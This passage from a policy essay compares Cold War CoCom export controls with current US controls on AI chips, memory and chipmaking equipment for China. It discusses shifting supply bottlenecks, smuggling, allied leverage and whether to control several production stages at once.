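The Trump administration has asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese plants. Stopping this work could breach ASML's contracts with its customers. In Congress, an early plan to ban servicing of restricted machines has become a requirement to get American permission first. Withdrawing service would put real pressure on China, but that pressure may weaken once governments use it, because Chinese engineers would have more reason to learn the work themselves. Huawei has already hired many former employees of ASML and other equipment makers.

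The newest advantage of today's controls over CoCom's is tracking. Software can report an AI chip's location without the monthly visits that Nixon's plan required. On November 30, 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. If software could have located the chip testers in the Bruchhausen case, Fairchild would not have had to rely on a dealer's word about where they were.

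A smuggler would have no reason to run such software, but Nvidia could at least use a missing report to identify which customer to investigate. Location is only part of the problem, as it was under Nixon's plan. A company in Beijing may be using a chip that correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, so officials enforcing the data-centre rule also need to know who is renting the chip.

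## What does the record predict when the AI hardware bottleneck moves?

CoCom's members could argue for years about which computers to control, but the scarcest part of AI hardware can change within a year. In early 2025 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. By mid-2026 it was memory, and that December the leading maker of AI processors said it had no spare capacity. A control that badly hurts China one year may therefore have little effect the next.

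CoCom's history suggests five predictions. Performance limits will go out of date, and control lists will grow. Leaks will move to the route that officials watch least. Allies that own the new bottleneck will gain a veto, and controls on production equipment will outlast controls on products. Events since 2022 support most of these, though the allies' veto has been weaker than the one members had in CoCom.

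### Why only the scarcest part counts

Suppose a country builds AI units that each need a processor, memory and packaging. Each year it can get enough processors for 1,000,000 units, enough memory for 500,000 and enough packaging for 700,000. Its output is the smallest of the three:

*output* = min(*processors*, *memory*, *packaging*)

Memory is the binding stage here, so the country finishes 500,000 units. The table shows how changes at different stages affect that total.

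| Change | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| A control removes a fifth of the processors | 800,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| A control halves the memory | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 700,000 | 250,000 |
| Memory supply doubles from its first level | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |

If a control removes a fifth of the processors, suppliers lose 200,000 sales but output does not fall, because the country had twice as many processors as it could use. Halving the memory supply halves output. If the memory supply doubles instead, packaging becomes the bottleneck, and a control on memory would have to remove more than 300,000 units' worth before it reduced output.

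In practice, a memory shortage limits the number of units less strictly than the example suggests, because designers can put less memory beside each processor, or use an older type, and accept a slower unit. The example also leaves out finished units from abroad. If the country imports or rents another 300,000, it has 800,000 in total, and halving its memory supply cuts that total by only 31 percent. Nvidia's H200 processors come with memory attached, so licensing their sale to China weakens the control on memory.

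### How long a control has to work

Suppose memory is the bottleneck for three years. The United States and its allies take 18 months to agree on rules and put them into force, and by then the target has stockpiled enough memory for another 12 months. The control reduces output for only the remaining six months of the shortage (36 − 18 − 12 = 6). Putting the rules into force six months sooner would double that time, but stricter rules would not extend it.

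Stockpiling has limits too. Once a shortage of a part limits how many units a country can build, setting some aside means building fewer units now, unless the country can buy extra from abroad. Stockpiling is easier before the shortage starts, so if officials wait for a shortage before they impose controls, the target may already have a stockpile.

### Where the shortages are in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of key components the leading AI chip designers use. Its *AI Chip Components* reports that processor wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips), packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have all been in tight supply since 2023.

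Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS, which places the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI found that, over 2025 as a whole, packaging and HBM limited production more than processors did.

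TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that the shortfall in CoWoS would narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year, and concludes that HBM had become the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on components for the main AI chips also rose, from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. This is only indirect evidence of scarcity, because newer processors also carry more memory.

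Memory may stay scarce for some time. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). But the other stages remain tight. In July 2026, AI chipmakers were still short of advanced processors and packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). In December, Broadcom, which also depends on TSMC, was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*).

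The same month, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told customers that the company had no extra wafers. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that Wei blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools in front of the heads of three toolmakers, ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. Wei had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but there were other signs of an equipment shortage. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, describes a shortage of equipment for making substrates, the small boards on which makers mount packaged chips.

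These shortages are in the world market, and China's binding stage can be different. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to expand. Memory therefore seems to be China's binding stage, even if TSMC's main problem is now tools.

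### Limits go out of date

Buyers got around the MTOPS limits of the 1990s by linking permitted computers together. The American chip rules of October 2022 dealt with this by limiting how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, as well as how fast it could calculate, but they restricted only chips that exceeded both limits.

The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its H100 processor from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 in most AI work. Nvidia made the A800 from the older A100 in the same way. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024.

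The slower connections did make chips working together spend more time waiting for data. One expert quoted in the study estimated that a Chinese firm could need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s. That is probably too pessimistic for well-written software, because programmers can arrange the work so the chips exchange less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's despite being trained on fewer and less advanced chips.

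In October 2023 American officials dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips mainly by calculating speed, which brought the H800 under export controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated slowly enough to comply but had more HBM than the H100. The new limit therefore let through a good supply of HBM, and a shortage of it later held back Chinese production.

This fits the prediction, but the limit failed faster than CoCom's usually did. Ordinary computers took years to reach CoCom's speed limits, while Nvidia designed a chip to get around the 2022 rule within months. The 2023 limit has also become outdated in the slower way, as chips improved. The H200 exceeds that limit, but Washington began considering H200 sales to China after Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell generation.

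### Lists grow

Since imposing its first broad controls in October 2022, the United States has extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more types of equipment, dozens more countries and some rented computing. It did not control HBM until December 2024, 26 months after the first controls, and Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile it.

Packaging was still the main bottleneck in the world market when that rule appeared, so the rule was already in force when memory became scarcer. But it came late enough for China to stockpile memory first. The shortage that Reuters described came almost two years after the rule. Nobody has published a reliable count of China's HBM stocks, so it is unclear how much of that delay they explain.

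Many additions to the controls had little to do with bottlenecks. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington restricted six Chinese aerospace firms. In its first few months, the second Trump administration added 80 Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need licences for American technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden official as saying, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." The official was resisting pressure from the armed forces and other agencies to control more.

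CoCom's list also grew quickly in a crisis, the Korean War, but its members later cut it deeply. Today's controls have not grown steadily either, but the Trump administration's reversals on the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 did more to change who could buy a product than to remove whole stages of production from the list. In November 2026, Washington tightened its rules for packaging companies even though the packaging shortage had eased. The HBM control will probably stay in force too, even if memory becomes plentiful.

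### Leaks move to the least policed route

Soviet buyers bought openly where they could and used smugglers for the rest. Chinese buyers have more routes. They have ordered chips designed to comply with the rules, bought restricted ones through front companies, and rented others abroad. TSMC may also have made millions of controlled AI chips for Huawei, according to Galeev and Sastry.

AI chips are easy to smuggle because they are small and valuable. Journalists reported that smugglers had sent $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China during the second Trump administration. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. Washington has licensed about 880,000 less advanced chips, which could give China far more hardware than the smuggling that journalists have found. But the true amount of smuggling is surely larger, and the restricted chips are often better than the licensed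 ones.

As in the Bruchhausen case, enforcement is much slower than fraud. American officials say that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while an investigation of its purchases may take years. One Chinese firm on the Entity List dissolved itself and created a successor, which soon formed ties with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft.

Renting was simpler because it was legal, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (January 2026) still described offshore data centres as a way around the controls. The November rule on data centres may lead customers to use smaller ones below its threshold, but it is too new to tell.

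Scarcity has now created a black market in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. The high price suggests that the control is working, since nobody would pay it if the memory were easy to get, but it also gives smugglers more reason to take risks.

The evidence fits the prediction but does not prove that enforcement on one route drove buyers to another, because many used several routes at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that the controls assume officials can detect diversion, remote use and the linking of weaker chips but give them no means of doing so. Nvidia's new location checks will help with finished processors but not with loose memory stacks, which do not run Nvidia's software.

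### Allies gain leverage, but not quite a veto

Under CoCom, Washington needed its allies' consent for a new restriction. It no longer does, but it still needs them to enforce the rules, and which ally matters most depends on where the bottleneck is.

South Korea is the most important ally when memory is scarce. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung had 33 percent, and the American company Micron had 18 percent (figures are rounded). If the South Korean companies stopped following the rule, Washington would lose most of its control over HBM.

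This position helped South Korean companies win waivers for their factories in China, but it did not stop the United States from restricting HBM. The Dutch government gave way on some lithography exports and refused to intervene on others. These allies can weaken or delay a control, but they lack the veto they would have had in CoCom.

The next bottleneck could give South Korea more leverage. Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean company, makes the bonding machines that memory makers use to build HBM. It warned that demand for them could exceed supply from 2027, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*. Hanmi has reason to emphasise demand because it sells the machines, but if it is right, Washington will want to limit its sales to Chinese memory makers. If Washington relies on the machines' American parts to do so, Hanmi will have a reason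 to replace those parts.

Controls also cost allies fewer sales during a shortage. While HBM is scarce, SK Hynix can sell its whole output outside China, so it loses little by obeying the rule. ASML should also lose little when TSMC wants more tools than it can get. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of overcapacity after the present boom. If that happens, companies with unsold memory would press their governments to reopen the Chinese market. CoCom's allies, too, were most willing to loosen controls when their own industries needed orders.

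### Controls on equipment last longer

The Bucy Report predicted that controls on production know-how and key machines would matter more than controls on products. The evidence since 2022 mostly supports this. Nvidia got around the first limit on chips within months, and Chinese firms have found ways to buy or rent restricted chips. ASML, by contrast, has never sold China an EUV lithography machine.

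SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used older DUV machines to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei, and it has also made 5-nanometre chips. These figures are labels for chip generations, and smaller numbers are more advanced. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that far fewer of SMIC's chips were usable than of TSMC's. TSMC, meanwhile, began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025.

Memory has followed a similar course. In October 2026, CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, within two months. Only about 20 to 30 percent of its chips met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Reuters adds that American controls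 keep CXMT from some of the most advanced equipment, which makes the gap harder to close.

There is less evidence about packaging. Chinese chipmakers complain mainly about memory, so they probably have enough packaging for their current output. But if CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 50 percent, it would get twice as many working chips from the same production. Packaging could then become China's binding stage, as in the example.

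Equipment controls can still fail if they come late. A stockpile of HBM runs out after some months, but the DUV machines that Chinese firms bought before the Dutch and Japanese restrictions can keep making chips for years. The delay therefore did more lasting harm to the equipment controls than to the HBM controls.

The EUV control may have lasted because ASML is the only supplier, rather than because EUV machines are production equipment. CoCom controlled chipmaking equipment too, but several companies made it, and the Soviet Union acquired thousands of pieces. The better prediction is that a control lasts when few companies can make the machine and the buyer needs their help to run it. Huawei is trying to end that dependence on suppliers, and plans to build lithography machines at a research centre with about 30,000 employees.

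### Where the Soviet precedent fails

CXMT's low yields resemble the Soviet trouble with mass production, but CXMT is in a much stronger position. It already earns 10 percent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, and it has to compete for customers. Soviet managers had little to gain from introducing a new chip, whereas CXMT can expect to sell even an inferior one at a high price.

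The HBM control helps create that opportunity. Few Chinese designers would choose CXMT's memory if they could buy freely from SK Hynix, since CXMT's is slower and will probably cost more. The control reduces Chinese output now, but the shortage also gives CXMT customers, whose purchases fund it while it learns to produce a substitute that may eventually make the control ineffective.

Chinese firms have also reduced their need for the technology they cannot buy, which is hard for any export control to prevent. When Huawei lost access to 7-nanometre chips, it built mobile network stations with much older 28-nanometre ones. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how AI developers adapted by using permitted hardware, better software and models that need less computing power.

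Some critics go further and argue that the controls have made China stronger. Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects chip controls to strengthen China's AI and chip industry. He points to Turkey, which built a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones, and to encryption software, where American firms lost ground until Washington lifted export restrictions in 1999. Lewis chose cases that support his argument, but he accepts that a few controls succeeded, such as those on designs for jet engine parts, because they protected know-how.

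As with CoCom, nobody knows how fast China would have advanced without the controls. It was paying for a domestic chip industry before 2022, so not all of its recent progress is a response to them. Chinese companies and local governments have also wasted some AI processors by stockpiling them inefficiently, according to Galeev and Sastry, much as Soviet agencies once competed for the same computers.

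CoCom is also a poor guide because companies need AI processors in very large numbers, which favours today's controls. A few smuggled computers could help Soviet engineers design a missile, but a small leak of AI processors matters less. China can have a good processor and still have far too few of them. Huawei's best processor in early 2026, the Ascend 910C, was only slightly weaker than the H200, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites estimates that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still be growing, since these shares would mean an increase of about a quarter if Nvidia's capacity tripled over those two years.

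### Should governments control several stages at once?

Controlling several stages reduces the need to guess which one will be scarce next. The country in the earlier example can get processors for 1,000,000 units, memory for 500,000 and packaging for 700,000. If governments cut each supply by a fifth, output falls from 500,000 to 400,000. The memory control alone causes that fall, but the packaging control limits output if the country then finds a new source of memory. The country could then build only 560,000 units, instead of the 700,000 it could build without the packaging control.

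Controlling a part while it is still plentiful also limits stockpiling. If the United States had restricted HBM together with processors in October 2022, Chinese firms would have had much less time to stockpile it.

Controlling several stages has immediate drawbacks, however. In the example, suppliers lose sales of 200,000 processors and packaging for 140,000 units, although only the memory control reduces output. Each stage also involves another government with its own interests. Processors depend mainly on Taiwan, HBM on South Korea and lithography on the Netherlands, and Japan makes many of the other tools. China can retaliate against any of these suppliers' governments. A long control list also leaves officials less time to review the most important sales, as CoCom's did.

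Specialists disagree about how much to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, and three would control exports of AI chips. Only one, by Scher and colleagues, would also limit other chips and access to cloud computing. But seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are. The proposals are for treaties that would limit AI in many countries, so they are not advice about China. A registry would still be useful for export controls, because it tracks finished processors regardless of which component is scarce.

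The strongest case is for combining controls on a few advanced machines, and on their servicing, with controls on the scarcest components. Machine controls affect processors, memory and packaging alike, but a ban on new machines mostly limits how fast China can expand and does little about factories already running. Component controls take effect sooner but also lose their effect sooner. Adding every stage that might one day become scarce would repeat CoCom's mistake with its industrial list.

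Governments could instead agree in advance on rules for the next likely bottleneck and put them into force only when a shortage appears. In the earlier timing example, that might cut the delay from 18 months to three, so the control would work for 21 months instead of six. Chinese buyers would probably learn of the plan and stockpile more, because today's governments would find it much harder than CoCom did to keep such a plan secret. If buyers doubled their reserves to 24 months' supply, the control would still work for nine months, but they might buy more than that.
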